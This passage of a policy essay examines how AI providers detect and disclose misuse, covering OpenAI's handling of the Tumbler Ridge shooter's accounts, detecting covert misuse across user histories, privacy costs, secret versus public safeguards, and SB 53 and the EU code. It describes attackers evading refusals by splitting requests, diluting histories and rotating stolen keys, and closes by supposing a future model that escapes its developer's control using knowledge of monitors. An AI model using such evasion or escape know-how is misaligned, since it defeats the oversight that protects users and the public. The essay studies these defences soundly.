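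OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban her and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referring her to the police.

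The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) draws on an analysis of her conversations. 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, puts the total at more than 28,000 exchanges since August 2023. She imagined mass shootings in at least 39 chats. About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police, and some thought the chats might point to a real plan. Managers and lawyers decided against calling, partly because they took the chats for fantasy and partly to protect her privacy.

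Two days after the ban, Van Rootselaar logged in with a second account she already had and continued similar conversations for months. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but discovered this account only after the police named her. Checking only new sign-ups wouldn't have caught the account, because it already existed.

OpenAI's reasons for not telling the police are disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overruled staff who recommended a referral. OpenAI denies this. The company has also argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm on the victims' side.

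In the example of the ten accounts, banning an account ended the harm it could do, but here the danger came from a person with guns, who could act without ChatGPT. Neither watching nor blocking her was a good substitute for telling someone who could intervene. She learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, and she continued her conversations on an account that nobody had connected with the first. Leaving the first account open might have given OpenAI more evidence, but only if staff had kept reading and been ready to act on it.

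Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later. The right account is also easier to pick out afterwards. Suppose a company flags 1,000 equally alarming accounts, and one of their owners will go on to kill. Referring them all would send the police to 999 other people, some of them novelists or teenagers with violent fantasies. Many people would accept that for a chance of saving eight lives, but fewer would if the company had flagged 100,000 accounts.

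OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company sees a potential risk of imminent violence. She added that mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June. It had made some of these changes before the shooting. After meeting Canadian ministers, it also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

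Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI says it isn't legally responsible for the killings. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies are accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

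### What many requests reveal that one does not

OpenAI's failure to connect two accounts had terrible consequences, but providers also have to connect requests within a single account. In Anthropic's review, a Russian procurement manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked mundane on its own, but together they showed an attempt to get round European export controls. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less reliably when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

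*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to look at a user's requests together. The researchers collected dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. They tested whether detectors could distinguish harmless-looking fragments of those questions from fragments of ordinary questions on similar subjects.

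Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Detector | Judging single prompts | Judging a user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), as released | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
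| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Without special training, the small detector was only slightly better than guessing. It did better on ordinary jailbreak prompts, scoring 0.71, because they look more like the dangerous questions they are based on.

Brown and colleagues first tried to judge a user's history by giving the detector only the most recent prompts. That worked when many of those prompts were harmful, but an attacker could hide earlier harmful prompts by asking enough innocent questions afterwards. They then scored every prompt and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones for each user, however old they were. A second model used this list to decide whether to block the user. The change helped the larger model they tested much more than the smaller one, perhaps because the larger model was better at seeing how separate questions fit together.

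Even with a score of 0.86, on average 14% of the harmless users, or 1,400 out of 10,000, would look more suspicious than the attacker. This test was harder than everyday traffic because its "harmless" users also asked about sensitive subjects. Someone who only wants recipes should look much less suspicious. But Brown and colleagues found that attackers could still cause many more false positives by mixing in enough harmless requests.

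Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if the provider waits for them. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a flag is four times as common on attackers' requests as on other people's. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is only about 0.04%. After five independent flags it is about 9%, and after eight about 87%. (The calculation ignores requests without a flag, which count slightly in the user's favour.) A provider that banned people after the first flag would remove thousands of harmless users for every few attackers. Watching suspects for longer is therefore often kinder to those who are harmless, because they may never be banned and have to appeal.

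Several flags are much stronger evidence of misuse than one only if they are independent. A security researcher may set off the same flag every day for the same innocent reason, and the eighth flag then adds almost no evidence to the first.

Brown and colleagues also assume that the provider can trace all the requests to one person. Attackers can prevent this by spreading their work over several accounts or using other people's. One French-speaking hacktivist rotated through stolen API keys, which mixed the hostile requests with those of the keys' owners. In another of Anthropic's cases, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared a single account. A detector that treated the account as one user would combine their histories, and might attribute misuse to the wrong person or miss it entirely.

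### The privacy cost of watching everyone

A provider doesn't know in advance which users it needs to watch, so it has to screen everybody. Software does most of the screening, but staff read what it flags. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users. If a company with 300 million users flagged one account in 10,000, its staff would read the private conversations of 30,000 people, most of whom had probably done nothing wrong.

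Those conversations can be extremely personal. Van Rootselaar wrote repeatedly about suicide, and ChatGPT tried to discourage or redirect her in more than 2,000 messages, often suggesting a doctor or emergency services. Other people in distress might hide their thoughts from a chatbot if they believed it could lead to a police visit. They would then miss any help it could have given them, and the company would not see the warning signs.

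Judging users by their history also requires storing some of it. The method Brown and colleagues tested needs only a few prompts per user, which is much better than storing everything, but those are the prompts the user would least want a stranger to read.

An investigation can expose people who never chose to share their data with the company conducting it. Over ten days, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. When Anthropic examined this traffic, it found internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies. Requests relayed by another developer, Xiaomi, contained the names and contact details of hundreds of users.

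Even a targeted search can cover mostly innocent work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had dangerous uses.

Some business customers use a zero data retention service, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, and those customers kept reaching Claude through it after the first bans. Ending these services would help investigators, but it would also expose the confidential work of legitimate customers. Anthropic wants to offer its most capable biology models only to vetted users and to keep at least some data about their use. That would concentrate the loss of privacy on people who ask for dangerous capabilities instead of spreading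 it across all users.

Wider identity checks make bans harder to escape, and they might also let a provider read fewer of its users' conversations. Anthropic already asks some users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve. But a dissident may have the same reasons as a fraudster to use a false name, and an identity check attaches a real name to everything the user has told the chatbot.

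Companies can't guarantee the records they keep for safety will stay with their safety teams, either. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). OpenAI also lost an attempt to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The survivors have a strong reason to want those records, but a court could also order a company to hand over the chats of someone it had watched by mistake.

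## Which parts of a defence should be public and which secret?

A provider can decide separately whether to disclose each part of a defence: its existence, the uses it forbids, the features it looks for, its thresholds, its decision in each case and the consequence for the user. For example, a provider can tell all its users that it watches suspects without telling a particular suspect that they are being watched.

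### Six separate decisions

Announcing that a defence **exists** gives attackers a reason to be careful or go elsewhere, but little help in beating it. Professional testers who knew that a network might contain decoys still fell for them. Honest users gain more from the announcement, because they can decide whether to accept the monitoring. Journalists and regulators also learn that there is something to ask about. A temporary trap may need to stay secret until it has been used. Valve's hidden data in Dota 2 would have caught few cheaters if the company had announced it in advance, so Valve explained it afterwards.

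Honest users need to know the **forbidden uses** to stay within the rules, and a provider can more easily justify banning a user if it has already published the rule they broke. Attackers learn little from published rules, since they already know that providers forbid malware and fraud. Biology needs more care, because an attacker could use a precise list of the experiments that most worry a provider to choose which ones to try. The provider can publish the general category and show the full list only to vetted specialists and auditors.

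**Detection features** are the signs a classifier uses, such as a phrase, a payment method or the hours when an account is active. Publishing them helps attackers most when a feature is easy to change, like the subject lines used by phishers on Facebook. Publication would also let outsiders notice unfair features, such as treating all payment cards from one country as suspicious, but an auditor could look for these without making the list public.

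Attackers can stay just below a published threshold. Suppose a provider reviews any account with five flags in a week. An attacker who knows this can send four flagged requests a week from each of 20 accounts without triggering a review. Suppose instead that the provider gives each account its own secret threshold, chosen at random from two to ten. Four flags then trigger a review of one account in three on average, and the chance that all 20 escape review is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. The provider could publish this method of setting thresholds without helping the attacker much.

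Random thresholds treat similar people differently, though. Two researchers could send the same four requests and only one would have their messages reviewed by a stranger. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is a review, but closing only one researcher's account would be hard to justify.

Disclosing the **decision in a particular case** helps an honest user correct a mistake but also helps an attacker plan the next attempt. Whether to disclose it depends heavily on the kind of misuse.

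The usual **consequence** of misuse should nearly always be public. A penalty can't deter people who don't know about it, as in Lazear's example of speeding fines. Honest users also need to know what they can appeal. Attackers could use this information to budget for lost accounts, but they would learn it from their first ban anyway. A provider may still have good reason to delay telling a particular suspect that it has contacted the police.

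### What security games recommend

Economists and computer scientists have studied similar choices with "security games", mathematical models in which a defender protects something and an attacker decides whether or where to strike. In the simplest models, disclosure works better for the defender. An attacker who can see that a building is well guarded may leave it alone, whereas secret guards can only respond once the attack begins.

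Zhuang and Bier found that a defender should prefer telling the truth if the attacker already knows everything relevant about the defender and honesty costs no more than secrecy. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (2010), their review of this research, examines why a defender might still hide or misrepresent its spending. One reason is that the defender may know things the attacker doesn't, such as how well its guards perform.

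Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) explored that reason in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, using a game with several rounds. In each round, the defender pays for either patrols or longer-lasting protection such as barriers. It then announces its choice truthfully, lies or says nothing. The attacker hears any announcement and decides whether to attack. If the protection has strength *e*, an attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*).

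In one example, the target is worth 20 to both sides. A weak defender's patrols have a strength of 2 and a strong defender's have a strength of 4, so an attacker gains an average of 20/3 (about 6.7) against the weak defender and 20/5 (4) against the strong one. The attacker initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is weak. The defender loses nothing by telling the truth, 1 by staying silent and 2 by lying.

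| Cost of attacking | Whom an informed attacker would attack | What the defenders do in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | Both tell the truth |
| 4 | Only the weak one | The strong one stays silent, the weak one tells the truth |
| 6 | Only the weak one | The strong one stays silent, the weak one does so a third of the time |
| 8 | Neither | Both tell the truth |

Secrecy is useful here only when the attacker would attack some defenders but not others. When attacking costs 6, silence is a sign of strength, because strong defenders always stay silent and weak ones usually don't. The attacker still thinks a silent defender has a 75% chance of being weak. Attacking one would gain 0.75 × 6.7 + 0.25 × 4 ≈ 6 on average, which only matches the cost, so the attacker is no longer sure that attacking is worthwhile.

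In other examples, a defender lied. It found patrols expensive, so it bought barriers but announced patrols. This could work for more than one round if the attacker never discovered the truth. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a defender who lies might lose its credibility in the long run, an effect the model leaves out.

They also found that secrecy and deception were "relatively rare and difficult to obtain" in their results, although real defenders often use both. They suspect that the model's attackers are unrealistically rational. The case for secrecy may be even weaker than the table suggests, because the calculation assigns a large penalty to any weak defender whom the attacker mistakes for a strong one. Without that penalty, when attacking costs 4, a weak defender could apparently copy the strong one's silence for 1 and avoid a later loss of about 6.

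The model fits an AI company poorly in one important respect. Silence can indicate strength only if it is expensive, but an AI company can usually stay silent about its classifiers for free. A company with poor safeguards would stay silent too, so attackers could learn little from silence. Attackers can also test the safeguards themselves, thousands of times if necessary, whereas the attacker in the model learns only from announcements, the results of attacks and, in some versions, the previous round's defences.

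*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a defender should reveal how many guards it has. In its example, a police station protects three districts, with one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. A successful attack gains the attacker 12 in districts A and B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. An attack on a district with a patrol gains nothing.

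Suppose the police publish how many patrols they have and how likely each district is to get one. With one patrol, they cover A and B each half the time and lose 6 on average. With two, they cover A and B each seven-eighths of the time and C a quarter of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 from any district, so the police lose 1.5 on average.

If the police hide the second patrol, the attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell which days have two. With the hidden patrol, the police now cover A and B completely on two-patrol days. The attacker still prefers A or B, because the average gain there is 3, compared with 2 in C. The police lose 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on two-patrol days, so secrecy cuts their average daily loss from 3.75 to 3.

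The result reverses if catching an attacker in district C is worth 8 to the police, perhaps because it leads them to a gang. On two-patrol days, public coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between the districts, and Guo and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker attacks the one that is better for the police. That is now C, where an attack gives the police ¼ × 8 − ¾ × 2 = 0.5 on average, compared with zero under secrecy.

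Guo and colleagues proved that hiding patrols never does worse than disclosure in a zero-sum game, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. They then simulated games in which the two sides' interests were only partly opposed. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exactly opposed), secrecy did better on average only above about 0.93.

Most AI misuse is probably not zero-sum, because a provider also cares about its honest users. When a classifier blocks a student, the student and the provider both lose, and no attacker gains. The police example leaves out this kind of loss because the police never arrest an innocent person. Distillation may be closer to zero-sum, since much of what a rival gains by copying a model is business that the provider loses.

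The police also keep the day's patrol locations secret in both versions. They publish the probability of finding a patrol in each district, as a provider would if it announced how it randomises its thresholds but not the threshold for each account. The example therefore doesn't support publishing everything, and it suggests hiding review capacity. A provider with only one reviewer on duty at weekends can promise to investigate serious flags without telling attackers when it is short of staff.

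The attacker in the example strikes once, whereas a misuser can try a chatbot repeatedly and learn from each answer. Neither model includes anything like a refusal notice. The models can inform decisions about publishing a defence's general strength, but not about whether to tell someone that a classifier has just flagged them.

### Three kinds of misuse

To decide which parts of a defence to make public, a provider has to consider how hard it is to check an answer, how much harm one successful attack can do, how many honest people make similar requests and how easily an attacker can go elsewhere. These factors differ greatly between biological weapons, hacking and scams.

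| | Weapons biology | Hacking with code | Scam text in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | Slow and expensive, often in a laboratory | Usually quick, by running the code | Almost free, by reading it |
| Harm from one success | Potentially catastrophic | From trivial to very serious | Small for most messages, large for some victims |
| Honest people with similar requests | Fairly few specialists, but many students and patients with related questions | Many programmers and security workers | Almost anyone who writes messages |
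| Moving elsewhere | Possible, but probably to less capable help | Possible, with some loss of ability | Very easy |
| Tell the user about a block? | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the provider acts |
| Most useful secret measure | Investigating the account after a block | Linking related requests and accounts | Tracing the whole network before a ban |

Hiding a block would hinder attackers most in **biology**, where checking an answer can take weeks. But a visible refusal withholds the dangerous information just as well, and it doesn't leave a medical researcher relying on a bad answer. A safety margin like the one around Fable 5's classifiers makes the refusal less useful to attackers. The provider can also investigate after one or two serious flags, since few people have an innocent reason to ask repeatedly about making a virus more dangerous.

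The best defence for biology is therefore a visible block combined with a secret investigation. Anthropic did much the same in the chikungunya case. The exact boundary and the features should stay secret.

This mix puts much of the burden on honest biologists. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourages providers to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. It acknowledges that precise safeguards take more effort and innovation than broad ones.

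**In hacking**, a provider gains little by hiding a block on exploit code, because the attacker can run the code and see whether it works. Honest programmers benefit a lot from being told about the block. Secrecy is somewhat easier to justify for vulnerability searches, where an empty report is hard to check, but a defender who trusted one might leave a dangerous flaw in place. The provider should still disclose blocks and reserve secrecy for account-level monitoring, which can connect small tasks that look innocent on their own.

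Security professionals need a way past visible blocks, and verified-access programmes provide one. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with exploits and 1,000 of them are attackers. If a programme approves 80% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers, it admits 79,200 honest people and 50 attackers. Only about 0.06% of its members are attackers, so the provider can relax its safeguards for members.

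Outside the programme, 19,800 honest people and 950 attackers remain. Attackers make up 4.6% of that group, up from 1%, so a flag on an unverified user is stronger evidence of misuse. Honest people whom the programme turned away also come under more suspicion, and some of them may be independent researchers who can't show that they work for an established company. A provider could publish rejection rates by country and type of applicant so that outsiders can see who is losing access.

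Verified users shouldn't get access to everything. OpenAI limits each approval for its Daybreak Blue tier to a particular person or service, model, product and workspace or project. Specialist cybersecurity models need separate approval under Daybreak Red, and customers who use GPT-6 Cyber must also list the internet addresses they will connect from. These limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen login. OpenAI warns customers that approval doesn't define which systems they may test. It tells customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the agreed scope and to stop when nobody is available to review it.

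**In scams**, blocking single messages is much less useful. A romance scam can begin with a friendly greeting indistinguishable from an honest one, and a scammer who gets a refusal can easily write the message with a downloaded model. Silently degrading the output is also pointless, because the scammer reads the text before sending it.

The provider should concentrate on patterns across accounts, such as the same invented life story in hundreds of conversations. It can publish the rule and say that it looks for patterns, but keep the patterns secret. If it traces a whole network before banning it, it may also find bank accounts that the police or a bank can freeze, since scammers have to tell victims where to send their money. Losing those accounts could hurt the scammers more than losing access to a chatbot. The provider should not delay the ban for long if victims are losing money every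 day, and it should warn the victims it can identify.

### Keeping hidden measures accountable

Each of these mixes includes something secret, so outsiders need ways to check that providers use the secret parts properly. A provider could start by publishing which subjects its hidden measures cover, what they can do to an account and roughly how many people they affect. If it later extends them from biology to ordinary coding, it should announce the change. That would address the worry that a silent safeguard could spread to new subjects unnoticed.

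The provider should also publish how often it flags users by mistake, as both a percentage and a number of people. If 5% of flagged users are innocent, that means 50 people when the provider flags 1,000 and 50,000 when it flags a million.

An independent auditor can estimate the percentage of flags that are mistaken from a small random sample. If the auditor reviews 400 flags and finds 40 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, assuming the auditor's own judgments are right. Missed misuse is much harder to measure. If the classifier misses misuse in one conversation in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. That would be expensive and expose thousands of innocent people's conversations. Auditors could instead test the classifier with attacks of their own.

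Auditors who depend on a provider for future work may hesitate to criticise it. The EU's code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A regulator could choose the auditor and have the provider pay a fixed fee.

Time limits would help wrongly flagged users whom neither the provider nor an auditor notices. A hidden restriction could end after 14 days unless a staff member reviews the account and records a reason to renew it. If nobody reviewed the case, the user would be restricted for two weeks at most. An attacker could also wait for the restriction to end, so the provider might keep monitoring the account afterwards.

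Providers could also tell people afterwards. Shostack suggested a version of this for organisations whose own networks are attacked. They would disclose attacks at a random time after cleaning up, but keep a randomly chosen 20–50% secret. Shostack argued that revealing the rest would deter attackers by exposing their tools and make the defender more credible.

Choosing at random which detections to keep secret stops attackers from treating silence as proof that nobody noticed them. Suppose a defender detects half of all attacks. If the defender eventually reveals every detection, attackers who hear nothing know they were not detected. If the defender keeps a random 30% of detections secret, an attacker who hears nothing still has a 23% chance of having been detected.

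Random selection would be unfair to wrongly flagged users, because some would never find out. A provider should eventually notify every flagged user and rely on the delay alone for protection. An attacker would learn less from a late notice, because the provider may have changed the classifier by then. Delayed notice wouldn't satisfy European law where a company has to explain a restriction by the day it starts, but a provider could still use it to tell people that staff had read their conversations.

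Decoy answers would still be unsafe, because a notice that arrives two months later can't help someone who has already acted on a false answer.

### What the law makes companies publish

Recent laws already divide safety information into public and secret parts. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

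*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must include their thresholds, which in this law are the levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous. Developers don't have to publish the score at which a classifier flags a request.

With each new model, developers must also publish its intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. A company might argue that a safeguard affecting only a tiny share of requests, like the one Anthropic hid in Fable 5, isn't a "generally applicable" restriction.

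Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers can usually tell that something is missing and roughly why. They must also keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

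The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a hacker closely directs does not. Nearly all scams also fall outside the definition. Companies can keep their defences against ordinary misuse much more secret than their defences against catastrophic risks.

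Legislators weakened the law's outside checks before passing it. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the state's attorney general. The final law omits this requirement. It also exempts companies' reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, although the state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

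The EU's voluntary code of practice gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can follow the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act or show compliance in another way, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. It includes the safeguards and their limitations, the topics the model should refuse and the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. The companies can redact only what national security law requires.

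The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies can remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code's rule on public summaries doesn't require them to describe or justify what they removed. The code lists training a model to "provide unhelpful responses" as an example of a safeguard, without saying that users should know when this happens. A company could therefore report silent degradation to the AI Office and leave it out of the public summary, though other European laws might still require a notice.

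The code does more than SB 53 to open safeguards to outside testing. Signatories must normally give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could use this access to measure how much a safeguard reduces the dangerous help a model gives, but not how many real customers a company has wrongly flagged. Neither SB 53 nor the code's rule on public summaries requires companies to publish that number.

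### Could published safeguards teach future models?

Companies train AI models on public text, which can include descriptions of their safeguards. If a future model tried to escape its developer's control, it might already know what the monitors look for and when staff would intervene. A model with the same knowledge could also advise a human attacker. Companies would struggle to keep published details out of training data, because news articles and forum posts repeat them. On this argument, companies should share their protocols confidentially with approved organisations rather than publish them, just as fraud investigators avoid telling criminals how they were caught.

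The argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check defences they don't know about. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and the companies disclose evidence that lets public bodies verify their claims. If companies kept their defences secret, the state would still be trusting them but would have little means of verifying what they said. Critics could challenge Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5, for example, only because the company had described it in public.

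Confidential sharing would meet part of this objection. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft US guidance by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, recommends that developers state what they will share with governments, with the public and with nobody, and that they report some information directly to the government. Officials could then examine details that would be dangerous to publish. But they may lack the staff or expertise to notice a problem, and the public would have no way of knowing if they missed one.

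The argument about future models is much stronger for some details than for others. A capable model could guess that a company scans for requests about dangerous viruses, so publishing that fact reveals very little. It couldn't easily guess the exact features, the thresholds or the wordings that a classifier misses. Those details would also help a human attacker most, and SB 53 and the EU's code already let companies withhold them.
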